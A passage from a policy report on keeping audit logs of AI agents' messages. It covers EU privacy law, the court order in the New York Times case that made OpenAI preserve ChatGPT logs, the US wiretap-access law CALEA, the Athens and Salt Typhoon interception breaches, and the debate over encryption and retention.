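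The ICO also ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November. The responses will inform its guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The call is not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the ICO will take the code into account when it enforces the law.

Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 ICO requests for evidence. One concerns structured, tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions. Another concerns audit trails that show what an agent did "and with whose data". An event log could meet both requests without storing the full text of any message. It would still hold personal data, because it would have to identify the people whose data the agent used.

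### Confidentiality between machines

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects messages in transit. Article 5 requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications over public networks without the users' consent. Whether this stops someone from recording traffic between agents depends on where they capture it.

The directive clearly restricts internet providers. It takes its definition of a communications service from EU telecoms law, which includes transmission services for machine-to-machine traffic. A provider that copied the messages between the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent could not defend itself by arguing that software, not a person, wrote them.

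The hotel is in a better position because it is one of the parties. The directive also allows businesses to record communications as evidence of a commercial transaction, if the recording is legally authorised. That covers records kept for a booking dispute, but not a log the hotel keeps to study how agents behave. The directive defines a user as a natural person, so if two agents negotiate while their owners sleep, it is not obvious who the users are or who could consent.

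A neutral gateway between companies is harder to classify. If it carries messages for the public, it may be a communications service and need users' consent to store them. If it acts only on the hotel's instructions, it is probably in the same legal position as the hotel. EU law's category for messaging services may not apply, because it generally requires a person on at least one side of the exchange.

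The directive also requires consent before anyone reads information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A software company that recorded an agent's messages on the traveller's own laptop and collected them for later audits would probably need that consent.

In 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive. The proposal's preamble stated that confidentiality should apply to the transmission of machine-to-machine communications. The European Parliament and the member states never agreed on a text, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive therefore remains in force, and operators have to use its older definitions and the national laws that implement it to work out what they may record.

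### Ways to keep less

Engineers and regulators suggest several ways to keep a useful log with less personal information in it. Each of them costs the auditor something.

Pseudonyms limit an auditor the least. The hotel replaces the traveller's name with "guest 4471" and stores the list linking the two separately. An auditor can still follow the request for a step-free room through the conversation, but needs help from whoever holds the list to match a complaint to a record. If every hotel uses its own numbers, the auditor also cannot see that several hotels have failed the same traveller.

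The log remains personal data for the hotel, which can consult the list, but it may not be personal data for an outside auditor. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case between the EDPS and the EU's bank resolution agency, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. Free text often makes identification possible. For example, anyone who knows the family could recognise a wheelchair user and a sister with a nut allergy who spent two particular nights in Vienna.

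Redaction before storage goes further, because the hotel's software deletes names, passport numbers and health details before it writes the log, but filters miss some of them. If a conversation contains 20 such details and the filter catches each with 99 percent probability, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 percent. At 95 percent, it is 64 percent. Even if the filter catches them all, the log may still contain personal data, since the hotel can use the dates and the room type to find the guest in its reservation system.

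A filter that removes health details may delete the auditor's key evidence in the dispute, the request for a step-free room. The hotel could instead replace the request with a neutral entry, such as "room requirement: requested, not confirmed". That would show that something went wrong without revealing the disability, but the auditor would have to trust the software that classified the sentence. Redacted text also no longer matches a hash or signature made from the original. The parties can hash each field separately so that removing one leaves the others verifiable.

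With separate keys, the hotel keeps the full text but encrypts each booking with a separate key, which another department or an outside body holds. The auditor loses nothing in a particular dispute, because the key holder can release the key to that booking. Random sampling and searches for price-fixing become much harder, because they require keys to many conversations that nobody has complained about. At 32 bytes each, keys for the 20 billion conversations a month in the earlier cost estimate would fill only 640 gigabytes, at about $13 a month. Protecting the keys and checking requests for them would cost far more.

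The encrypted text remains personal data for the hotel as long as the hotel can obtain the key. If the key holder destroys every copy of the key, nobody can read the conversation as long as the encryption remains secure. This is a practical way to erase one booking from an append-only log or from backups.

Keeping only hashes, as Sharif's format does, removes the most data, but the auditor then learns nothing about a message unless someone else supplies it. A hash can also still be personal data, because short entries can be guessed, just as room prices can. Many Canadian passport numbers have two letters and six digits, so there are 676 million possibilities. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could recover the number in under a second by trying them all. The hotel has not really erased the data if it deletes such an entry but leaves its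 hash in a tombstone, as Sharif's format provides.

As with AP2's checkouts, the remedy is to hash the message together with something unpredictable, such as a long random value. Once the hotel has deleted both the message and that value, it can no longer test guesses against the hash. The hash alone is then probably no longer personal data, but the entry's timestamp and trace identifier may still identify the traveller.

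The traveller can make such a hash useful again by keeping the conversation and the random value at home and producing both in a dispute. Keeping them requires no legal basis, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. The hotel does not have to store the health details for an audit, and it cannot claim that the traveller invented the request.

This arrangement works only if the traveller kept a copy and wants to produce it. It doesn't help investigate price-fixing between two hotels, because an investigator would need a copy of the content that neither hotel could erase alone. Under the GDPR, whoever kept that copy would have to justify holding the conversations of every guest whose hotel did nothing wrong.

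## The court order that made OpenAI keep its chat logs

From May to September 2025, a US court order barred OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those users had asked it to erase. No other AI provider seems to have come as close to being required to keep everything.

The order came out of a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train AI models, and other news publishers later sued too. They also claimed that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced their articles for users. The best evidence for that claim would be OpenAI's output logs, which hold users' prompts and the model's replies. OpenAI was regularly deleting some of these logs, as it had promised in its terms.

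In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, to stop the deletions. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that many chats had been deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to keep, in a separate store, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a privacy law required the deletion.

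### Whose conversations it covered

The order did not reach all of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, set out the company's retention terms and the products affected:

| Product | OpenAI's normal terms | While the order applied |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it | OpenAI had to keep deleted chats |
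| ChatGPT Team | The same, with each user in control | OpenAI had to keep deleted chats |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators choose the period | Exempt |
| API, standard terms | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| API, zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | Nothing to keep |

Other companies' software, including their agents, uses OpenAI's models through the API. If the hotel's agent in Vienna had run on the standard API that summer, the order would have covered the traveller's request for a step-free room, because the agent passes incoming messages to the model as input. According to OpenAI, the judge accepted for the time being that the company would keep only what it could capture immediately, which was the text of prompts and replies.

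### Would deletion have destroyed evidence?

The publishers' argument depended on which users delete their chats. In a second order on 16 May, Wang (2025) repeated a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January. In it, a user finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users delete more than others do, a sample of the remaining chats will understate the copying.

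In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that nobody had produced any evidence of this. It said it already held tens of billions of consumer conversations, enough for a representative sample. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data was irrelevant to their claims.

The effect of the deletions depends on how many chats users delete and how much more often those chats contain copied articles. If users delete 1 percent of chats, and these are ten times as likely as the rest to contain a copied article, the true rate is 9 percent higher than the rate among the remaining chats, which would hardly change the case. If users delete 10 percent instead, the true rate is 90 percent higher. The public versions of the court filings black out the share that users deleted, and nobody could learn how deleted chats differ without looking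 at some of them.

That is a good reason to keep a random sample of deleted chats, but a weaker reason to keep them all. The judge asked for a way to compare the two groups, and on 27 May she endorsed OpenAI's proposal for doing so, but she left the full order in force in the meantime.

The publishers' argument was weakest for the API. OpenAI deleted all standard API logs after 30 days and customers could not choose which ones to delete, so nobody could use deletion to hide an infringing request. The judge still kept the API under the order.

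OpenAI also objected that full compliance would take months of engineering, although the public version of its filing leaves out the exact time and cost. It argued that people who used ChatGPT to understand a relative's illness or draft a business plan had relied on being able to delete those chats, and that business customers had built its retention terms into promises to their own clients. In an earlier letter, OpenAI (2025) said the order required it to disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, as well as to businesses and governments.

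These arguments did not persuade either judge. Judge Wang had asked in January for a legal reason why OpenAI could not keep the data, "as opposed to why you would not". She considered that question resolved once OpenAI said it was taking steps to comply, but relevance and proportionality remained open. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. He also noted that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

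Users had little chance to speak for themselves. Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked on 16 May to join the case to oppose the order, as Law360's *OpenAI* reported. OpenAI's objection mentions a motion to intervene that complained of "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties". The court denied that motion on procedural grounds. In June the magistrate judge also turned down Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user who had compared the order to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. She answered that a company keeping its own data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. The people whose deleted chats OpenAI was keeping therefore had to rely on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, although it had its own reasons for opposing the publishers.

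### From everyone to 89 websites

The duty to keep new data ended by agreement between the two sides on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI return to its normal deletions but required it to keep most of the data it had already set aside. It made an exception for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where deletion rights are strongest. Lightcap wrote in October that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data, which dated from April to September.

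OpenAI also had to keep logs from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were. The order began as general retention, which covers everyone regardless of suspicion, and ended as targeted retention, which covers named people or organisations. The publishers could probably have asked for something like the narrower version from the start, at least for sites they already suspected of republishing their work.

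### Twenty million conversations

The preservation order only required OpenAI to keep the logs. The publishers needed a separate order to read them, and the argument over access lasted longer than the preservation order.

According to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, OpenAI says the Times first sought 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that the logs often ran to more than 5,000 words and might include addresses or passwords. The publishers accepted 20 million as a first step. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes, left out deleted and temporary chats, the kind that the preservation order was meant to save.

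OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in *Order* on 7 November 2025 and told OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that OpenAI had removed identifying details and that a protective order already restricted what the lawyers could do with the evidence. She also cited a case against Anthropic in which a California court had ordered the company to produce a whole sample of 5 million records.

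OpenAI warned in a letter, quoted by Willison (2025), that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations "without first narrowing for relevance". It argued that courts do not let people who sue Google read through millions of unrelated Gmail accounts. The comparison has some merit, but the publishers had a reason to want even the chats that contained no copied text. OpenAI's defence was fair use, a rule of US law that permits some copying, and those chats could help show what people mostly used ChatGPT for.

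Judge Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that had satisfied the magistrate judge: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, Stein added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. He also considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business.

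This reasoning applies less well to agents. The sister with the nut allergy never gave the hotel's AI provider anything herself; the traveller's agent passed on her details without asking her. A court might still allow disclosure, but it would need a different justification.

People disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* called the protection offered by de-identification "nonsense", since researchers have repeatedly traced supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. A lecturer cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* criticized OpenAI instead, saying that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

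OpenAI's first attempt at removing personal details removed too much. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say in a motion for sanctions that the sample arrived in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. In a chat of 5,000 words, that would be about one every five words. The magistrate judge called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

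In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI had compiled 78 million of them by June 2023 and had already removed the identifying details, so it could have supplied them much earlier. OpenAI replied in May that the 78 million had been open to inspection for over a year.

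OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, or one in about 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Because the count is so small, a second sample of the same size could easily have contained 15 or 33. At the same rate, a sample of 120 million would have contained about 144 and cut the margin of error from about 40 percent to 17. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, that rate would imply about 24,000 reproductions.

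The publishers dispute that the sample is representative. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen logs because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They think the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, the kind most likely to draw on current news.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial.

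### Checking whether OpenAI complied

The substituted logs also raise the possibility that OpenAI broke the preservation order by deleting chats from the sample after 13 May 2025. The publishers allege that it did, and that it took no steps to prevent this because compliance would have been hard. They also say OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them at least 24 times after the lawsuit began. OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), and points to the millions of dollars it spent on producing evidence.

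It is unclear from the public record who is right, partly because much of the testimony is redacted. In February 2026, nine months after the order, the magistrate judge still described "how and whether" OpenAI had complied as an open issue. She was supervising one company, the opposing parties were motivated, and witnesses testified under oath. A regulator checking the agent logs of thousands of companies would know much less about each one.

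An OpenAI engineer estimated in August 2025 that removing personal details from 20 million logs would take three to four weeks. But according to the publishers, the company had spent two and a half months retrieving and cleaning the logs by the end of October.

### Customers who pay for no record

Businesses have to request zero data retention from OpenAI. It appeals most to firms that handle other people's confidential information, and OpenAI mentions API customers in law, health care and finance in its objection. A law firm that puts a client's documents through an agent does not want a second copy at a company it does not control, where someone could steal it or a court could order its release.

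The preservation order gave API customers another reason to want zero data retention. OpenAI had promised to delete standard API customers' data after 30 days, but the order overrode that promise because of a lawsuit that didn't involve them. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their data. Willison, a software developer, thought that paying customers might well move to providers that could still keep their retention promises.

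Standard retention periods differ between providers. In autumn 2025, Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them, and otherwise for 30 days. Google deleted chats in its Gemini app after 18 months by default, or within 72 hours if the user had turned off the activity history. Whether an auditor can still find a conversation a year later may therefore depend on a setting that someone chose for an unrelated reason.

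A universal logging duty would conflict with zero-data-retention contracts more directly than the court order did, because it would require providers to create records that those contracts forbid. If legislators exempted the contracts, two hotels that wanted to fix prices through their agents could buy one to avoid being logged. If legislators overrode the contracts instead, providers would hold privileged legal files and medical records that any later litigant could try to obtain.

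A third option is to put the duty on the customer. The hotel would log its agent's messages at its own gateway, and the model's provider would keep nothing, much as in the Spanish regulator's "no log" policy for shared components. This leaves the contract unchanged, but the party with the most to hide would hold the record. The duty would also cover companies that run open models on their own servers, which a duty on AI providers would miss.

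The OpenAI case gives little guidance on enforcing such a duty between companies. It mostly concerned people's chats with one provider, and one court could change the terms as problems appeared. The three agents in the Vienna booking might use three providers with different retention terms, and a court that wanted the whole exchange might need an order against each provider.

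## The US wiretap-access law of 1994

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which the U.S. Congress passed in 1994, requires telephone companies to be able to intercept a particular customer's communications once a court or another lawful authority has approved it. They do not have to record anyone else, or record that customer before the order arrives. The order against OpenAI, by contrast, covered almost every user because a few of their chats might matter.

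Congress passed the law because police feared that new technology would prevent them from tapping telephone calls. An officer with a warrant had been able to attach a recorder to a suspect's line, but this worked poorly with mobile phones, call forwarding and digital exchanges.

### What a carrier must be able to do

CALEA requires carriers to have four capabilities. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications". It must be able to do the same with call-identifying information, such as the number dialled. It must be able to deliver both in a form that the police can receive away from the carrier's premises. It must be able to do all this unobtrusively, while protecting everyone else's communications. An employee of the carrier has to activate any tap at the exchange, so the police cannot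 do it themselves.

A similar duty for agents would fall on gateway operators. An operator would have to be able to copy the messages of one named agent, such as the hotel's agent in Vienna, and pass them to an investigator without alerting the hotel. Copying is easy for a gateway that already decrypts traffic. Isolating one agent is harder than isolating one phone, because the agent's owner can start another under a new identity in seconds. If legislators also adopted the rule about employees, the operator could not let another agent approve the interception.

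A duty to provide wiretap access would not have helped the traveller who found six steps in front of the room. Interception starts after someone becomes a suspect, and nobody suspected the hotel's agent when it took the booking. The duty would be more useful against two hotels whose agents fix prices, if the agents keep exchanging messages after an investigator has grounds for a warrant.

In return, the law leaves almost everyone's communications unmonitored. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) surveyed police forces, prosecutors and federal agents. Of the 723 offices that replied, 641 had conducted no electronic surveillance in 2004.

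CALEA leaves the technical design to industry. No law enforcement agency may demand a particular design or forbid a new feature, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, to set a better one. Under a similar law for agents, the IETF or the companies behind A2A could decide what a gateway must be able to hand over.

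This protects companies from unworkable rules, but the process was slow. The telephone industry's standard of December 1997 left out nine features that the FBI wanted. The FCC ordered carriers to provide six of them in 1999. An appeals court sent four of the six back for reconsideration in 2000, and the FCC confirmed all six in 2002, seven and a half years after Congress passed the law.

### Which services the duty covers

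The duty applies to telecommunications carriers but not to information services, which store, process or retrieve information for their customers. The exemption covers "electronic messaging services", software that lets senders' and recipients' computers share data, images or writing. That definition dates from 1994 but fits A2A quite well. CALEA also exempts private networks, which would probably include a network connecting a company's own agents.

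The FCC can treat a newer service as a carrier if the service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and doing so is in the public interest. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the agency used this power in 2005 to extend CALEA to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet telephony services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

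Universities, technology companies and civil liberties groups challenged the extension in the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that broadband was an information service, as the FCC itself had decided under another statute, and that CALEA therefore exempted it. In June 2006 the court upheld the extension by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the two statutes could classify the same service differently, while the dissenting judge, Harry Edwards, thought Congress had plainly exempted broadband. Agent gateways don't replace telephone service today, but if most people came to book hotels and doctors' appointments through agents instead of by phone, the FCC could argue that they do, as it did with broadband.

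Under CALEA, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communication unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. A gateway that terminates TLS connections would usually meet both conditions, but one that forwards end-to-end encrypted messages would not. Neither would a company that supplied the encryption software but never held the keys. A company can therefore avoid this duty by designing its product so that the company cannot decrypt the messages.

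| Who handles the messages | Does CALEA apply today? | What a similar duty would give an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's internet provider | Yes, since the 2005 extension, if the hotel were in the US | Times, sizes and encrypted data |
| A gateway that decrypts messages | Probably not, as an information service | The full text |
| A gateway that forwards end-to-end encrypted messages | Probably not, for the same reason | Times, sizes, addresses and encrypted data |
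| The publisher of the A2A specification | No | Nothing, because it carries no messages |
| A company whose agents talk only to each other | Probably not, as a private network | Nothing, if the exemption stayed |

### Who paid

Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. The final accounts are in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), and the carriers and police gave their own figures for the 2006 audit:

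| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Software licences from equipment makers | $451.7 million |
| US government | Installation and testing at fixed-line carriers | $7.5 million |
| A wireless carrier | Making its network compliant | About $40 million |
| Another wireless carrier | Voice and data interception | About $14 million |
| A fixed-line carrier | 747 switches at nearly $24,000 each | About $18 million |
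| Police | One wiretap with CALEA features | About $2,200, against $250 for a traditional one |

Congress took back the remaining $40.3 million in 2007. The FBI had bought the licences in bulk so that carriers could get the software free, but carriers still had to install and activate it. By 2006 the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of fixed-line switches had working CALEA software, compared with about half of the older wireless switches and 90 percent of the newer ones. The auditors could not confirm these figures because carriers did not have to report whether they complied and nobody had a complete list of carriers. A regulator of AI agents would have the same difficulty verifying compliance.

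By then the fixed-line switches mattered much less. Of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004, 88 percent were for portable devices, and the auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending more on fixed lines. Agent protocols change faster than telephone exchanges did. A2A went from first publication to a stable version in eleven months, so if a law took ten years to implement, the money might go towards changing gateways that few agents still used.

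The fixed costs would be hardest on small companies. One internet telephony provider had agreed to pay a contractor about $100,000 to develop its interception system, then $14,000 to $15,000 a month, plus $2,000 per interception. Its first year would cost at least $268,000 even without any interceptions. By comparison, the small firm in the earlier cost estimate could store its agents' text for $1.44 a month. Interception software for a gateway may well be cheaper now, but being ready to intercept even one agent could still cost a firm of that size more than storing the text of all its agents.

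Police paid too, because carriers may bill them for reasonable expenses. Of the 82 surveyed agencies that conducted surveillance, 31 said carriers' charges limited how much they could do. Sprint later agreed to pay $15.5 million over claims that it had hidden the cost of system upgrades in its wiretap bills, according to SC Magazine's *Sprint fined $15.5 million for overcharging feds for wiretaps*.

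### The Athens phone tapping

People without a warrant can also use an interception system. In August 2004, intruders began using the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to tap about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister, several other ministers, senior military officers and peace activists. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the method from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

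The Swedish company Ericsson made these exchanges, and a lawful tap on them used two pieces of software. One ran inside the exchange and sent a copy of the call to a police line. The other was a management program in which an operator entered each court order. An auditor could compare the list of orders with the list of active taps and find any tap that nobody had authorised. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but an upgrade in 2003 had installed the copying software anyway. The exchanges could therefore tap phones, but there was no list of authorised taps to compare with the active ones.

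The intruders altered 29 blocks of the exchange's code. Their additions, equivalent to about 6,500 lines, sent copies of the calls to other mobile phones and kept the list of targets out of the exchange's official registry. They could hide their work by typing six spaces after an ordinary command, which switched off the exchange's transaction log.

Vodafone noticed only because an update to the rogue software in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson's investigators then searched stored copies of the exchange's memory and found the tapped numbers. The copies also showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what they said.

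Much of the other evidence was gone. Vodafone kept the transaction logs for only five days because it needed the disk space for billing data, and a later upgrade wiped the access logs on two servers. Vodafone also removed the rogue software immediately, which probably warned the intruders. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not identify them. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

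Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports that the security researcher Matt Blaze saw the case as evidence that built-in interception functions attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed and also stressed logging and procedure. Both points apply to a gateway that can copy any agent's messages. Its operator would need to log every use of that function to a separate machine that an intruder in the gateway could not alter.

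### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group whose intrusions into US carriers became public in September 2024. The FCC counts at least eight US communications companies among its victims, and the campaign affected dozens of countries. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the group had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said it had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. If that included the names of people under surveillance, China could have learned which of its spies the FBI had found.

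In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell quotes US officials as saying that the intruders could "geolocate millions of individuals" and "record phone calls at will". The intruders may have done much less than they were able to do.

Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against built-in access than Athens, where intruders tapped phones through the interception software itself. According to the FCC, Salt Typhoon exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. It could have stolen call records from a carrier that had no interception system. But the data about police requests existed only because carriers had to help with surveillance.

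In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It based the ruling on the section that requires a carrier employee to activate each tap. Under that reading, carriers that failed to change default passwords or fix known flaws would probably be breaking the law. Biden administration officials, quoted by The Record, said basic precautions would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese".

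The FCC withdrew the ruling in November 2025 by two votes to one. It now reads the section as covering only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network. It also pointed out that courts limit "interception" to communications in transit, whereas the ruling had tried to also protect stored data. The new majority preferred voluntary cooperation and listed improvements that carriers had already promised. Three industry associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). An FCC Democrat objected that the decision gutted the agency's response to the attack (Cole, 2025, *FCC Rescinds Contested Biden-Era Cybersecurity Ruling*).

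As of September 2026, officials still considered Salt Typhoon a threat. A bill by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz would have government and industry write voluntary security practices within 18 months of its passage (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Even if Congress passed it by the end of 2026, carriers might not have the practices until mid-2028. Lawmakers who required agent gateways to have an interception function could avoid a similar delay by deciding from the start who must secure the rest of the operator's network.

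### The dispute over encryption

As telephone calls moved to the internet, some engineers asked whether the IETF should build wiretapping into its standards. Close to 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss the question. At a meeting in Washington, few people spoke strongly in favour and many spoke against, though a sizable part of the audience abstained. The IETF (2000) then decided, in RFC 2804, not to consider wiretapping requirements when it writes standards.

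The policy argues that laws differ too much between countries for an international body to design for them, and that an interception function makes a protocol more complex and so more likely to have flaws. A system that can secretly reveal messages to someone else also cannot guarantee privacy, even when nobody is using that function. The policy takes no moral position on wiretapping, but the IETF wanted any interception methods to be open to inspection. Cisco published its own design in *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004), with a note that it was not a candidate for an internet standard.

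The IETF defines wiretapping as deliberately delivering someone's communications to a third party without the sender or the recipients knowing, when the sender expects privacy. A "party" can be equipment that acts for a person, so the definition can include AI agents. Random monitoring of a large population counts only if someone then filters the results to find particular people.

The IETF took a stricter view of mass monitoring in 2014, after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of US and British surveillance. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), by Farrell and Tschofenig, treats widespread collection of content or metadata as a technical attack, whatever the motive. Under this policy, protocol designers should make such monitoring much more expensive or impossible where they can. A duty on internet providers to record all agents' traffic would conflict with the policy even if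 its purpose were safety. The formats Kühlewind and Birkholz have brought to the IETF are easier to reconcile with it, because the parties make the records themselves.

Police and prosecutors object that encryption makes valid warrants useless. For decades, a telephone company could carry out a judge's order to listen to a suspect, but now the way a company designs its product can prevent this. Metadata can show that two suspects spoke but not what they planned, and breaking into phones one at a time is slow and sometimes impossible. FBI officials told the auditors in 2006 that commercial encryption would hinder interception.

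It is hard to tell how often encryption stops an investigation. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated the number of locked phones it could not open. It had reported nearly 7,800, while press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. These figures concern stored data, so they are little help in estimating how often encryption keeps investigators from reading intercepted messages.

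*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen security researchers including Abelson, Anderson and Bellovin, argues against built-in access. Modern messaging systems discard keys soon after use, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last month's messages. Guaranteed access would mean giving up that protection or giving someone else another way to read the messages. Whoever held the extra keys would be a target for foreign intelligence services, and other governments would demand the same access.

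Two British intelligence officials suggested a way round this in 2018. The messaging company would silently add the police to a conversation as another participant, without changing the encryption. The Vienna hotel's agent would encrypt its offer for both the traveller's agent and an investigator, while its software showed only one recipient. This would avoid the need to store master keys, but users could no longer trust the software's list of participants, and an intruder who took over the function could add anyone.

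Neither the Athens nor the Salt Typhoon breach tested such a scheme, since ordinary phone calls are not end-to-end encrypted. End-to-end encryption would have protected the prime minister's conversations from the compromised exchange in Athens, but it would also have defeated a lawful tap there. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether anyone can build an access method that only lawful users can use, and the researchers have the better evidence on that point.

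After the Salt Typhoon hacks, official advice moved closer to their view. In December 2024 CISA told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. But the FBI still asked for "responsibly managed" encryption, which would let providers decrypt messages under a warrant.

Other governments have pressed for access. Early in 2025 the UK secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted backups accessible, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers. The US director of national intelligence said in August that the UK had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press had reported a new order limited to British users. In its 2025 plan for police access to data, the European Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026. In the US, CALEA's encryption clause remains in force, and the Warner–Cruz bill concerns only security.

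### Recording at the two ends

If the agents' owners keep the records, nobody has to break the encryption, because both agents have the readable text. The IETF's definition of wiretapping also explicitly excludes a recipient who passes on a private email. But this approach relies on owners such as the hotel to keep evidence against themselves, while the carriers that CALEA relies on usually have no stake in the conversation.

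A message is preserved if the operator at either end keeps its copy. If 5 percent of operators delete incriminating messages and agents deal with each other at random, both copies would be missing in only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of incriminating exchanges. That figure does not apply to two hotels that collude, since both would delete their copies.

US federal wiretap law generally allows a party to a communication to record it, or to consent to someone else recording it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The law covers data transfers as well as speech. An AI agent is not a person under the statute, but the company that runs it is, and a court would probably treat that company as the party. A US hotel could therefore log what a traveller's agent sends it. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some recordings. The hotel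 could ask for consent through a notice in its agent card, but it is unclear whether an agent's acceptance would bind the traveller.

An outside gateway is in a weaker legal position than the hotel, because it may count as a third party. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against Google proceed over an AI service that processed people's calls to other companies. The judge reasoned that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A gateway operator whose contract let it train models on the messages it recorded could face the same claim.

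## Europe's attempt to retain everyone's communications data

Unlike CALEA, which produces records only about people under suspicion, a 2006 European Union law required telephone and internet companies to keep metadata about every customer in case the police needed it later. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the law in 2014, but several countries have kept similar rules, and the European Commission has been working on a possible replacement.

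### The Data Retention Directive

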